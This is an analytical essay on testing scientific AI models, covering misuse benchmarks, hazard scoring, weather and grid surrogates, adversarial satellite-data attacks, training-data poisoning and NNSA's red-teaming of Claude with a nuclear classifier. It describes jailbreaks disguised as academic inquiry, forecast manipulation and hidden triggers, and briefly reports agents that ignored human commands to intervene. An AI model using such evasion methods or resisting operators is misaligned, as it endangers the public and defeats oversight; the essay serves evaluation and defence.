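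FORGE did badly on truthfulness. On SciQ, which has ordinary science questions with four options, it scored 15%, or 26% when the prompt included two solved examples. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97%. On open questions in four sciences, a GPT-4o judge gave FORGE a little under 0.5 out of 1 and o4-mini about 0.94. GPT-4o had also written the questions and reference answers, which might favour another OpenAI model, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

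The team estimated hallucination rates with two automatic detectors. One repeats a question and checks for contradictions between the answers, much like the entropy test. It flagged 45% of FORGE's chemistry answers and 23% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The other compares each answer with a reference, and it flagged 86% of FORGE's and 91% of Claude's. Because the rates depend so much on the detector, a single hallucination rate for a science model means little unless the tester names the method.

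To test robustness, the team added misspellings, synonyms and other changes that kept each question's meaning. FORGE lost less accuracy on the multiple-choice questions than any other science model, but its accuracy was already close to chance, so it had little to lose.

Two further tests concern misuse. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone attack people with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. HarmBench contains requests for harmful help, and its score is the share of requests that get a harmful response. The following table sets SciQ beside the biosecurity part of WMDP and the chemical and biological part of HarmBench:

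| Model | SciQ | WMDP biosecurity | HarmBench success, chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97% | 87% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 84% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 82% | 14% |
| Galactica | 80% | 63% | 56% |
| SciGLM | 89% | 61% | 92% |
| Darwin 1.5 | 64% | 43% | 14% |
| FORGE | 26% | 27% | 70% |

(In the two knowledge columns, o4-mini and Claude had no solved examples in the prompt and the other models had two.)

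FORGE gave harmful responses to 70% of the chemical and biological requests, even though its WMDP score was near the 25% expected from guessing. Its safeguards probably fail often, but it may provide little uplift for misuse, because answers from a model with little knowledge of biology are unlikely to work.

The low score may understate what the model knows, though. Without solved examples, FORGE got only 12% on biosecurity, well below the score expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to answer in the required form. Llama 4 Scout rose from 31% to 97% on SciQ once it had two examples. If testers fail to draw out what a model knows about weapons, it can seem safer than it is.

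o4-mini's 0% failure rate does not show that it is safe. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 chemical and biological requests. With no failures in 28 tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, and that limit does not account for a determined attacker rewording requests.

### When a high score means danger

Herron and colleagues treat high scores in college chemistry and biology as evidence of truthfulness and high scores on WMDP as evidence of potential for misuse, though both sets of questions draw on much the same knowledge.

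The results support this, as the seven models rank in almost the same order on SciQ as on WMDP biosecurity, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Seven models is a small sample and they differ in size and age, but a model is unlikely to become excellent at biology without learning some of what a biosecurity test covers. HarmBench results don't follow the same pattern, and the three most knowledgeable models were among the least likely to help with chemical and biological weapons.

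This makes a combined "trustworthiness" score misleading. Counting high WMDP marks in a model's favour rewards dangerous knowledge, while counting them against it rewards FORGE for performing poorly at science. A tester has to report knowledge and willingness separately and say who will have access to the model. A score of 87% on biosecurity questions may be welcome in a model for vetted staff at a defence laboratory but alarming in one that anyone can download.

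### Refusals and limits on knowledge

Developers have two main ways to address this problem. They can leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and train the model to refuse harmful requests, or they can remove the knowledge.

Refusals have the better record in SciTrust 2.0, since o4-mini scored high on science and no harmful chemical or biological request succeeded against it. But a harmful request can look like ordinary research. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, tested 22 commercial and open models using five methods of getting around safeguards. Models were especially vulnerable on science ethics and environmental safety when an attacker disguised a request as academic inquiry or process optimization. A laboratory assistant cannot simply treat academic inquiry as suspicious, because that is its normal use.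 The Claude series held up under attack, while the Llama series, which had seemed safe under direct questioning, became many times more likely to give harmful answers.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model avoids the problem of judging a user's intent. Madireddy describes Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It lowered WMDP scores to the level of guessing and left scores on general knowledge tests almost unchanged.

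But general knowledge tests are not a good measure of what a national laboratory would lose. Some of its scientists study pathogens in order to detect them and others design explosives, and they need the knowledge that the technique removes. A chemist checking which waste products must never go into the same container also needs some of it. Anyone with the weights could also try to retrain the model on the missing material, and a model with a search tool could look it up.

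I doubt either measure would be enough for a model that serves both the public and weapons scientists. It would be more promising to offer two versions, one with less of the hazardous knowledge for open release and one with all of it behind identity checks. The laboratory would then have to test each version for the harm that people who could realistically get access to it might cause.

### Newer tests from Shanghai

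The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds a family of science models called Intern-S1, also publishes safety tests. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how harmful an answer is, not only whether the model refused. The benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law, and 600 legitimate questions that use the same alarming vocabulary for defence, detection or emergency response. A model therefore cannot score well overall by refusing everything.

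Each answer to a hazardous question gets a score:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not. E is how far someone could carry out the instructions, from 1 to 4. To score E, a judge model checks the instructions against a list of necessary details and steps. N is how much the answer adds to what is already public, from 1 to 4. To estimate N, the system extracts technical claims from the answer, searches the web for each and judges how hard it would be to assemble them from scattered sources.

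Human experts agreed more when they rated parts of harm separately. Three PhD candidates graded answers to 173 questions, spending almost an hour and a half on each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.81 for E and 0.77 for N, but only 0.57 for a single overall rating of harm.

The formula still has some odd consequences. A useless answer to a question of the highest severity scores 1.25, while a complete and novel answer to one of the lowest severity scores 1. Because the formula adds E and N, clear instructions that anyone could find in a library can score five-eighths of the maximum for that question, although their uplift is close to zero. N is a useful approximation of uplift, but it can't replace a controlled trial.

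Li and colleagues ran the benchmark on 31 systems, including ordinary language models, science models and deep research agents, which search for sources over many steps and combine them into a report. The agents' average harm score was 32.3% higher than the ordinary models', and the agents refused less often. Perplexity Pro's best grades in Argonne's lab-style experiment came from its use of web search. The ability to find and combine scattered sources makes a research assistant more reliable and, on this evidence, more useful to an attacker. It also undermines any attempt to make a model safe by removing knowledge.

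The Shanghai laboratory also tests for loss of control. Its technical report on frontier risks covers seven areas, according to Tong and colleagues. Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation largely involve misuse. The other four are strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems, and these could cause harm without anyone acting maliciously.

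In tests of agents, Tong and colleagues found models that kept pursuing a goal and ignored commands from humans trying to intervene. EAIRA and SciTrust 2.0 have no comparable tests and treat technical risk mainly as the risk of error. Cappello and colleagues planned to add tests of chemistry agents and automated red-teaming, but did not mention checking whether a model would resist its operators.

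## Weather and power-grid models

Models that predict physical systems are in one respect easier to test than language models, because testers can later compare the predictions with what happened. Weather centres have done this for decades, for example by checking rain forecasts against rain gauges, and the national laboratories check their simulations against experiments in much the same way. These methods work well for ordinary error but badly against tampering, because they depend on the input data being genuine.

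### Checking a grid surrogate

The operator of a regional power grid might use a surrogate model to estimate the power flowing along each line from the demand in each town, the output of each power station and the lines in service. Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) should establish how far the operator can rely on those estimates. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025), an expert committee's report on DOE's use of large AI models, describes most of the checks involved.

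Verification begins with physics. Power does not vanish at a substation, so at every point i in the network

G_i − D_i = Σ_j F_ij

where G_i is the power generated there, D_i is the local demand and F_ij is the power leaving along the line to point j. Suppose a station generates 500 megawatts, the town beside it uses 100, and the model predicts 430 megawatts leaving along the lines. The model has invented 30 megawatts. Testers calculate this gap at every point for thousands of inputs and set a limit on the largest one. They also check that a line out of service carries nothing, and that units match, since mixing kilowatts with megawatts makes an answer wrong by a factor of 1,000. The committee also wants evidence that the results hold on different hardware and on a different mesh, the network of points at which a simulation does its calculations.

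A model can pass all this and still be inaccurate. Flows that balance perfectly may be on the wrong lines.

To validate a model, testers compare its predictions with measured power flows from hours it did not train on. Where measurements are scarce, they can use data from a validated simulation. But past measurements mostly describe a grid that operators kept stable, and a model can reproduce them without having learned what happens when a line fails. The committee therefore asks testers to change a setting or disconnect equipment in a simulator and check whether the model predicts the consequences. If an automatic controller will act on the model's output, testers should run the two together, because feedback between them can make a small error grow.

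Uncertainty quantification attaches a margin to each prediction. The margin is calibrated if, say, 90% of the true values fall inside the 90% range. One of the techniques the committee suggests, conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Take 999 past hours that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on a given line in each hour.
3. Sort the errors and take the 900th smallest, for example 12 megawatts.
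4. Report every new prediction with a margin of 12 megawatts, so that 480 becomes 468 to 492.

If new hours resemble the 999 old ones, the true flow will fall inside the range at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model's inner workings, but its weak point is the assumption that new hours resemble old ones. A model can also pass the test while failing in extreme heat. Suppose extreme heat accounts for 1% of hours and the range misses the true flow in all of them. If the range contains the true flow in 91% of the other hours, it still covers just over 90% of the total.

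The last step is to set limits on the conditions in which the model may be used. For the grid surrogate, these might be a range of temperatures, a range of demand and a maximum number of lines out of service. When an input falls outside the limits, software should raise an alarm and switch to a safer fallback, such as the last good value or a conventional controller. A model that fails a test in one set of conditions need not be withdrawn. The committee would restrict it to conditions where the evidence is good, or keep it in an advisory role until its developers have retrained it.

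The committee also recommends introducing models that control a grid or a fusion device in stages. The model first runs against a detailed simulator, then with the real control hardware, and then in shadow mode, where it receives live data and engineers log its outputs without acting on them. DOE should write down the acceptance criteria in advance. Any later change to the model, its data or its operating conditions would require a new round of tests.

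### What the National Academies recommended

The committee concluded that DOE cannot apply its existing methods for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification to foundation models without adapting them. A conventional simulation solves known equations, so its programmers may be able to trace a wrong answer to its source. A foundation model learns from mixed data, may give slightly different answers on different machines, and is often used for tasks that nobody had in mind during training. Companies may also withhold their models' weights and training data, which makes thorough checking impossible.

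Four of the National Academies' recommendations to DOE bear directly on testing:

- lead the development of VVUQ frameworks for foundation models, with checks on physical consistency and uncertainty
- give high priority to collecting data for training and validation
- establish and enforce standard protocols, and develop benchmarks, for training, documenting and reproducing scientific models
- explore strategies for AI assurance, red-teaming and countermeasures against adversarial use

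The report's wording is weaker on adversarial testing, which it only asks DOE to "explore", but a later chapter calls for misuse red-teaming in routine evaluations, along with usage logs, rate limits and a way to roll a model back. The report still covers accuracy in much more detail than attacks. For example, it describes how to test a controller's stability and timing but not how much effort a red team should put into fooling one.

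How much testing a model needs depends on how it is used. For exploratory research, the committee would accept reproducible results that obey physics. A model that informs a regulator would also need calibrated uncertainty and full records of its training. A model that controls equipment would also need guaranteed response times and a tested fallback. The committee thinks foundation models should stay in exploratory science, surrogate modelling and advisory work until DOE has suitable standards.

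Several fusion research groups have trained surrogate models that predict how a plasma will change over a short step, then feed each prediction back in to get the next, so errors carry forward. An error that grows by 5% per step is about seven times as large after 40 steps. A surrogate could therefore get excellent results on single-step tests that reveal little about its accuracy at the fortieth step. The National Academies warn that these surrogates are prone to such compounding errors and that the common designs do not guarantee that predictions obey conservation laws.

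### Surrogates for nuclear weapons

Models are hardest to validate when nobody can run a full-scale test. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its weapons laboratories maintain the stockpile using simulations, experiments on materials and components, and records of old tests. According to the National Academies, specialists consider simulations of critical components good enough to replace full-scale experiments in design, but getting there took decades of work and extensive testing to calibrate the simulations.

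A surrogate adds another layer. Its total error can be no larger than the sum of two gaps:

|surrogate − reality| ≤ |surrogate − simulation| + |simulation − reality|

A surrogate that matches its simulation perfectly also reproduces the simulation's mistakes. The laboratories can compare the surrogate with the simulation as often as they like, but they can check the simulation against reality only where they have physical data. The committee's conclusion that AI will require more physical experiments is therefore especially important here.

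The laboratories are also tuning foundation models with classified weapons knowledge. One use is to sort images and past findings from inspections of stockpile components, so that experts can focus on changes that might affect a weapon's performance. The committee worries that staff could rely too much on such models and make poor design decisions, and it reports that the laboratories are working on the problem. It says foundation models can also speed up experts' work on urgent national security analysis more generally, but are not yet reliable enough to trust.

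### ECMWF's AI forecasts

Weather forecasting offers a much better test because new observations arrive every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs a physics-based system called IFS and an AI system called AIFS. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago as input, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step using its own predictions. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

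ECMWF began running AIFS four times a day in October 2023, alongside its physics-based system. This resembled the committee's shadow mode, except that ECMWF also published the AIFS forecasts. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) reported in *AIFS* that this early version produced skilful forecasts of upper-air conditions, surface weather and tropical cyclone tracks. AIFS became fully operational on 25 February 2025.

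Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, compared a revised version with IFS on the weather of 2023, a year outside its training data:

| Forecast | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|
| Upper-air pressure patterns and temperature, northern hemisphere | 12 to 24 hours better |
| Total rainfall over 24 hours | About a day better |
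| Wind at 100 metres and sunlight at the surface | About a day better |
| Rainfall of 1–10 mm | More skilful |
| Rainfall above 10 mm | Less skilful, and predicted too rarely |

"A day better" means the AIFS forecast for six days ahead is about as good as the IFS forecast for five. The rainfall scores compare forecasts with readings from weather stations. The upper-air scores compare them with ECMWF's own physics-based estimate of the atmosphere, and are a less independent check because each forecast also starts from that estimate.

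Earlier versions of AIFS also failed simple checks. They often predicted negative rainfall, and their predictions of convective rain (from rising warm air) sometimes exceeded the total. Forecasters had been changing negative values to zero after the model ran. ECMWF instead trained the model with a lower limit of zero, passing its raw output x through max(0, x), and made it predict convective rain as a fraction of the total. These changes improved rainfall forecasts, and most of the improvement disappeared when the team retrained the model without the limit on total rainfall. The team addressed only impossible values and did not try to enforce the conservation of mass or energy.

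When AIFS went into live operation in February 2025, version 1.0.0 replaced version 0.2.1. ECMWF had to release version 1.1.0 that August to correct a problem with the model's rainfall forecasts. The committee's rule calls for retesting after every change because a long trial of one version does not show that the next one works.

The US weather service followed in December 2025. Its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that its first operational AI model, AIGFS, improved forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks at longer ranges but predicted cyclone intensity less well than its physics-based model. Both agencies have kept their physics-based forecasts running.

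### Average scores and extreme weather

AIFS has trouble with heavy rain partly because ECMWF trained it to minimise mean squared error. The forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain and a 90% chance of none. The expected squared error is 2,250 for a forecast of 50 mm, 250 for a forecast of zero, and 225 for a forecast of 5 mm. The model therefore learns to predict 5 mm, which matches neither outcome and gives no warning of a flood.

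Cloud cover shows the same effect. Real skies are often clear or completely overcast, but AIFS predicts too many partly cloudy ones. Moldovan and colleagues also found that more training on long forecasts blurred the results further, although it can improve headline scores. They chose a compromise between accuracy and realism that they describe as subjective.

A second ECMWF model reduces the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of many forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. Its training rewards a range that is narrow but still reflects the actual uncertainty. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) found that the model was more skilful than the physics-based ensemble for most variables and did not smooth the weather in this way. An ensemble could show a forecaster the 10% chance of 50 mm directly.

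Apart from the smoothing problem, models may forecast extremes poorly because their training data contains nothing like them. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* ("Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but missing from the record.) They trained one copy of an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on the full historical data and another on the same data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then used both to forecast real Category 5 storms.

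The two copies were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker ones to forecast the Category 5 storms properly. Other copies, whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin, kept some skill in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

The equal average scores are the most important part of the result for testers, because a model can get the core of a large cyclone badly wrong without much effect on a global average. A core 500 km across, say, covers about 0.04% of the Earth's surface. Testers need separate scores for rare events and need to know whether the training data contained comparable ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), which evaluates probabilistic models on tropical cyclones, cites this experiment and another paper, *Physics-based models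 outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

However, AI models can forecast some extremes. In January 2025 a blizzard broke snowfall records on the US Gulf Coast, and AIFS indicated it ten days ahead, earlier than IFS. Moldovan and colleagues describe the blizzard as far outside the training data. Both systems also predicted more than 300 mm of rain in a day during floods in Queensland soon afterwards. Because the developers chose these two cases, they show that AIFS can forecast an unprecedented event but not how often it will. The cyclone experiment is better evidence on that point because the researchers controlled the model's training data. But it used an older model, and a snowstorm may depend more than a cyclone does on large-scale patterns that are already in the record.

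Testers can use weather models to simulate extreme storms instead of waiting for real ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to find small changes to Hurricane Fiona's starting conditions that made it turn west like Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The real Fiona had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method also worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes, and the researchers propose using such storms for emergency planning and as training data. Emergency planners who use one still have to check whether it could really happen or results from a flaw in the model.

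### False forecasts from altered observations

An attacker could run a similar search. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) examines whether small changes to the data could make GenCast, an open AI model from Google, produce a false forecast. Every forecast begins with an estimate of the current atmosphere, which weather centres assemble from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations. Satellites supply about 90% of the data, and many countries operate them. The paper considers an attacker who controls one of roughly a hundred satellites.

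Researchers picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centres and a date in 2022 for each. They added carefully chosen noise to the starting data from two days before that date, aiming to create a forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain. They capped the noise at 0.25% of the uncertainty that the data normally contain, which they consider less than one satellite's influence.

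On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the maximum of 0.25%, the average effects on the forecast were:

- wind faster by 30.7 metres per second, roughly the strength of a Category 1 hurricane
- temperature higher by 24.6°C
- 221 mm more rain in 12 hours

The attack could also hide real disasters. In tests on past events, the researchers removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from a forecast for South Asia, erased a European heat wave, and moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Hiding a disaster could kill more people than a false alarm, because people would not evacuate. Even in conditions that favoured the defender, statistical detection caught fewer than 3.1% of the alterations.

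These results do not quite show that somebody with one satellite could do the same. The researchers changed the assembled data directly, while a real attacker would have to get false readings through the process that combines them with other observations and a recent forecast. They tested a coarse version of GenCast with five forecasts per case. The attacker also needs full knowledge of the model, which is realistic because many leading weather models, including ECMWF's, are openly released. Some of the false forecasts were also suspicious. The one for the European heat wave put summer temperatures around the North Sea at only 5–10°C, which a human forecaster would surely question, although an attacker could aim for something more plausible.

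Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI forecasts unless agencies can fully trust their data. AIFS had already been operational for about two months when the paper appeared. A delay would also give up better forecasts of ordinary weather to prevent an attack that nobody is known to have carried out. It seems more practical to keep a physics-based model running alongside the AI model and investigate when their forecasts disagree sharply. The noise in the study was designed to fool GenCast and might affect a physics-based model much less. But both models would start from the same corrupted data, and the real atmosphere is also very sensitive to small changes, so agreement between the forecasts would not prove that the data was sound. Running the altered data through a physics-based model would show how much protection it gives.

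### Why VVUQ misses an attacker

GenCast was the leading AI weather model when the researchers attacked it. A model can be highly accurate and still have this kind of vulnerability because most VVUQ checks assume that errors in the data are accidental.

A simple approximation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose N numbers describe the atmosphere, and a small change δ to them shifts the predicted wind at one place by g · δ, where g records how sensitive that wind is to each number. If the changes are random, with a typical size of ε, some push the wind up and others push it down. Most of the effect cancels, and the typical shift is

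ε‖g‖

An attacker can give every change the direction that helps and concentrate on the numbers that matter most. With the same typical size of change, the shift is then

ε√N‖g‖

which is larger by a factor of √N. One state of the atmosphere in GenCast contains more than 5 million numbers, so the factor is over 2,200. The real model is not linear and the researchers imposed further limits, so this is only a rough guide. But a tester who adds random noise to the inputs and sees the forecast barely move has learned almost nothing about an attack. As with misuse, the tester has to search for the worst case.

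Each stage of VVUQ can miss an attack that alters the input data. Verification can miss it because a false hurricane can obey the conservation laws as well as a real one. In the Amphan test, the forecast even showed a plausible sequence in which the storm released its rain over the sea and died out. Validation uses past data that testers believe to be genuine, so it measures accuracy on different inputs from those the attacker will supply. The calibrated margins have the same weakness, because conformal prediction is reliable only if new cases resemble old ones, and the attacker chooses the new case. An ensemble may not help either, because members that all start from the same altered data can agree on the same false storm, and their close agreement then makes the forecast look reliable. The attacker also avoids setting off alarms for unusual inputs, the most obvious defence, by keeping the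 changes within normal noise.

Utilities use AI to forecast electricity demand over the next few hours, partly from smart-meter readings. Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues built a simulated grid for testing such forecasts. In *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability*, they write that the forecasts are fairly accurate in normal conditions but highly vulnerable to subtle changes in the readings. If a forecast is too low, the utility may not have enough power stations ready.

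### Mjölnir and other energy testbeds

In April 2026, DOE and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed to test for this sort of weakness in models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. According to DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and run adversarial tests on it. (CESER is DOE's office for cybersecurity and emergency response.) The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker has compromised part of the system. Utilities, vendors and laboratories can compare several models on the same tests to see which is the most robust and by how much.

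These tests are a useful addition to VVUQ. A utility choosing between two load forecasters can now compare how easily each is fooled as well as how accurate it is, and the more accurate one may be easier to fool. Few utilities could build such tests themselves.

The announcement does not specify the attacks, the scoring or a pass mark, and includes no results. A buyer therefore cannot tell whether a good score means that a model is robust or that the attacks were weak. The ranking could also change under an attack that the testbed does not include. Scores for the model alone would miss weaknesses elsewhere, such as a control room that accepts unsigned sensor data. A utility that rents a forecasting service may not have a model to upload.

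The announcement also does not mention testing whether a saboteur could use a grid model to plan an attack, although the National Academies expect such models to find weak points and predict how one failure leads to others. A high robustness score would not reduce that risk, so limits on who can use the model and how much grid data it contains would do more good.

DOE and Livermore added a second testbed, Stormbreaker, in July. It tests language models and agents in power systems, and its scope includes offensive use, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). Users can change one component at a time, such as the prompt or the available tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task harder until the system fails, a method that would suit forecasting models as well. Raising the temperature or the size of an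 attack step by step until a grid surrogate fails would give its operator a limit to work within, which a single score does not provide.

Another DOE laboratory, the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), is working with Cornell Tech on a framework for red-teaming AI models together with their developers. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* describes plans for the project to include a testbed with real hardware, which could show whether a false prediction would trip a breaker or whether other protection would stop it first.

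### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it by placing false examples in its training data. The *Nature Medicine* study that Chaturvedi and colleagues cite shows that as little as 0.001% false medical information may be enough. In a training set of 10 billion words, that share would be 100,000 words, about the length of a novel.

Standard medical exams missed the poisoning for much the same reason that global averages miss cyclones. An exam has a limited number of questions, and few or none may cover the subject the attacker chose. A poisoned model can even score higher than an unpoisoned one if its developers trained it well on everything else. Poisoning can also install the hidden triggers that random sampling tends to miss.

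The study concerned a language model, so the 0.001% figure does not apply directly to a weather or grid model. Physical models may be harder to poison in some ways, since false data must fit with neighbouring measurements and with physics. But Chaturvedi and colleagues give altered historical weather data as an example of the threat, and the risk is unusually concentrated because most weather models learn from a single dataset, ECMWF's ERA5 reconstruction of past weather. An undetected change to ERA5 could affect models from many developers, and comparing those models with each other might not reveal it.

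Moldovan and colleagues recommend retraining AIFS regularly on recent data so that it keeps up with changes in the physics-based system. This is good for accuracy, but it also creates further opportunities for tampering, because observations altered today could end up in next year's training data.

The National Academies want DOE to keep a record of every dataset used for a model, including a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the laboratory saved it, but not that the readings were accurate when they arrived. To check their accuracy, a laboratory needs independent measurements of the same thing, such as ground-station readings to compare with a satellite's. It also needs to keep some of these measurements out of the training data, so that an attacker who corrupts the training set does not also corrupt the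 test.

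## Nuclear weapons knowledge

The fear with nuclear weapons is that a language model's correct answers will help somebody build a bomb, whereas grid and weather models do harm mainly through their errors. Tests of nuclear knowledge are therefore tests for misuse. The best-documented ones concern Claude, a model built by a company, Anthropic.

### The red-teaming of Claude

In April 2024, nuclear specialists at the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, looking for ways people could use it to develop weapons. The pilot later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret setting. The pilot began about six months before President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum called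 for such tests.

Anthropic could not have done this alone, because the facts needed to check a model's answers about weapon design are secret. An engineer without a security clearance cannot tell whether a page of confident detail is accurate or invented. Weapons designers can tell, but they are not free to say. Confirming a correct guess would give away a secret, and even saying that a guess is wrong would rule out one possibility. Graders of the ChemRisk chemistry test don't have this problem, because they can look up the answers.

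Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The public knows which models NNSA tested and roughly for how long, but not how many questions the specialists asked or whether either model could provide significant information about nuclear weapons. The pilot is evidence that a government can test a company's model in secret, but outsiders cannot use it to judge whether Claude was safe.

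Chemistry allows more openness. In October 2026 the company Scale AI and the government's AI testing centre released DualChem, a benchmark they developed together, with 600 chemistry questions that have both good and bad uses. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The typical model got about 50% right and the best about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale reports the scores but withholds the test data so that developers cannot train on it. NNSA could in theory publish scores on secret questions too, but a foreign government would learn from a high score which company's model was most worth stealing.

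### A classifier for nuclear conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a tool that it had built with NNSA and DOE's laboratories. It is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic describes the process:

1. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company.
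2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from NNSA's example prompts, they generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. This way NNSA revealed no secrets and Anthropic revealed no users' conversations.
4. They ran the classifier on these prompts, and NNSA checked the results against the correct labels.
5. They refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

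The list solves much of the secrecy problem, because Anthropic could use it to recognise suspicious behaviour and build a defence without learning how a weapon works.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which is the source of the 96% in the company's announcement. These three figures also reveal the make-up of the test set. If h is the harmful share, then

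0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

which gives an h of about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. That makes roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 80 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures come from new prompts. If the team had already used the same prompts to refine the classifier, the results would look better than they should.

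A miss rate of 5.2% may matter less than it seems, because a would-be bomb builder probably needs many conversations. If misses were independent, the classifier would miss two dangerous conversations in a row only 0.27% of the time. But someone who finds a wording that the classifier misses can keep using it, so the true rate is probably higher.

### False alarms when danger is rare

About three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but dangerous conversations are rare in real use, so a larger share of alarms would be false there. The following example uses an assumed rate of dangerous conversations because nobody has published the true one.

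Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous. Among 10 million conversations, 100 are dangerous and 9,999,900 are harmless. A classifier that catches 94.8% of the dangerous ones raises about 95 true alarms. The number of false alarms for each true one is

f(1 − b) / (db)

where b is the share of conversations that are dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
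|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 95 | about 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | about 105 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | about 1 |

If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make more than 99% of alarms false. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, testers would need about 300,000 harmless conversations with no alarms. Overall accuracy wouldn't show whether the classifier works, because one that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate.

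The false alarms would also fall mostly on people with an honest interest in nuclear topics. Most chatbot users never mention anything nuclear, so the classifier would rarely flag them. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million conversations involve reactor engineers, physics students and others with such an interest, and the classifier flags 1,000 of these and no other harmless conversations. Its false-alarm rate is 0.01% over all conversations but 10% for this group.

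When a misuse safeguard blocks a legitimate question, that false alarm is a technical failure. For example, if a model refuses to tell a reactor engineer how to store spent fuel safely, the engineer might guess and cause an accident. Testers should therefore measure false alarms as they do other errors, and report results separately for engineers, medical staff and students.

Anthropic first deployed the classifier to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic, and it soon raised false alarms when news from the Middle East led people to talk about nuclear weapons. A second step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the red-teamers were using deliberately worrying prompts, and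 the miss rate among real users is unknown.

A second check can reduce the burden considerably. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms in the 1% row and kept 95% of the true ones, about 1,000 false alarms and 90 true ones would remain, or 11 to one. Anthropic later used a similar two-stage design for its wider set of safeguards. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, so the first can raise more false alarms without bothering users. The company also exempts some users from its blocking classifiers. This would suit a reactor engineer at a known utility, but the protection would then depend on verifying the engineer's identity and keeping the account secure.

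### Testing with and without safeguards

NNSA supplies the nuclear expertise, but the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) coordinates most government testing of company models. CAISSI was the AI Safety Institute at NIST until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its present name in autumn 2026.

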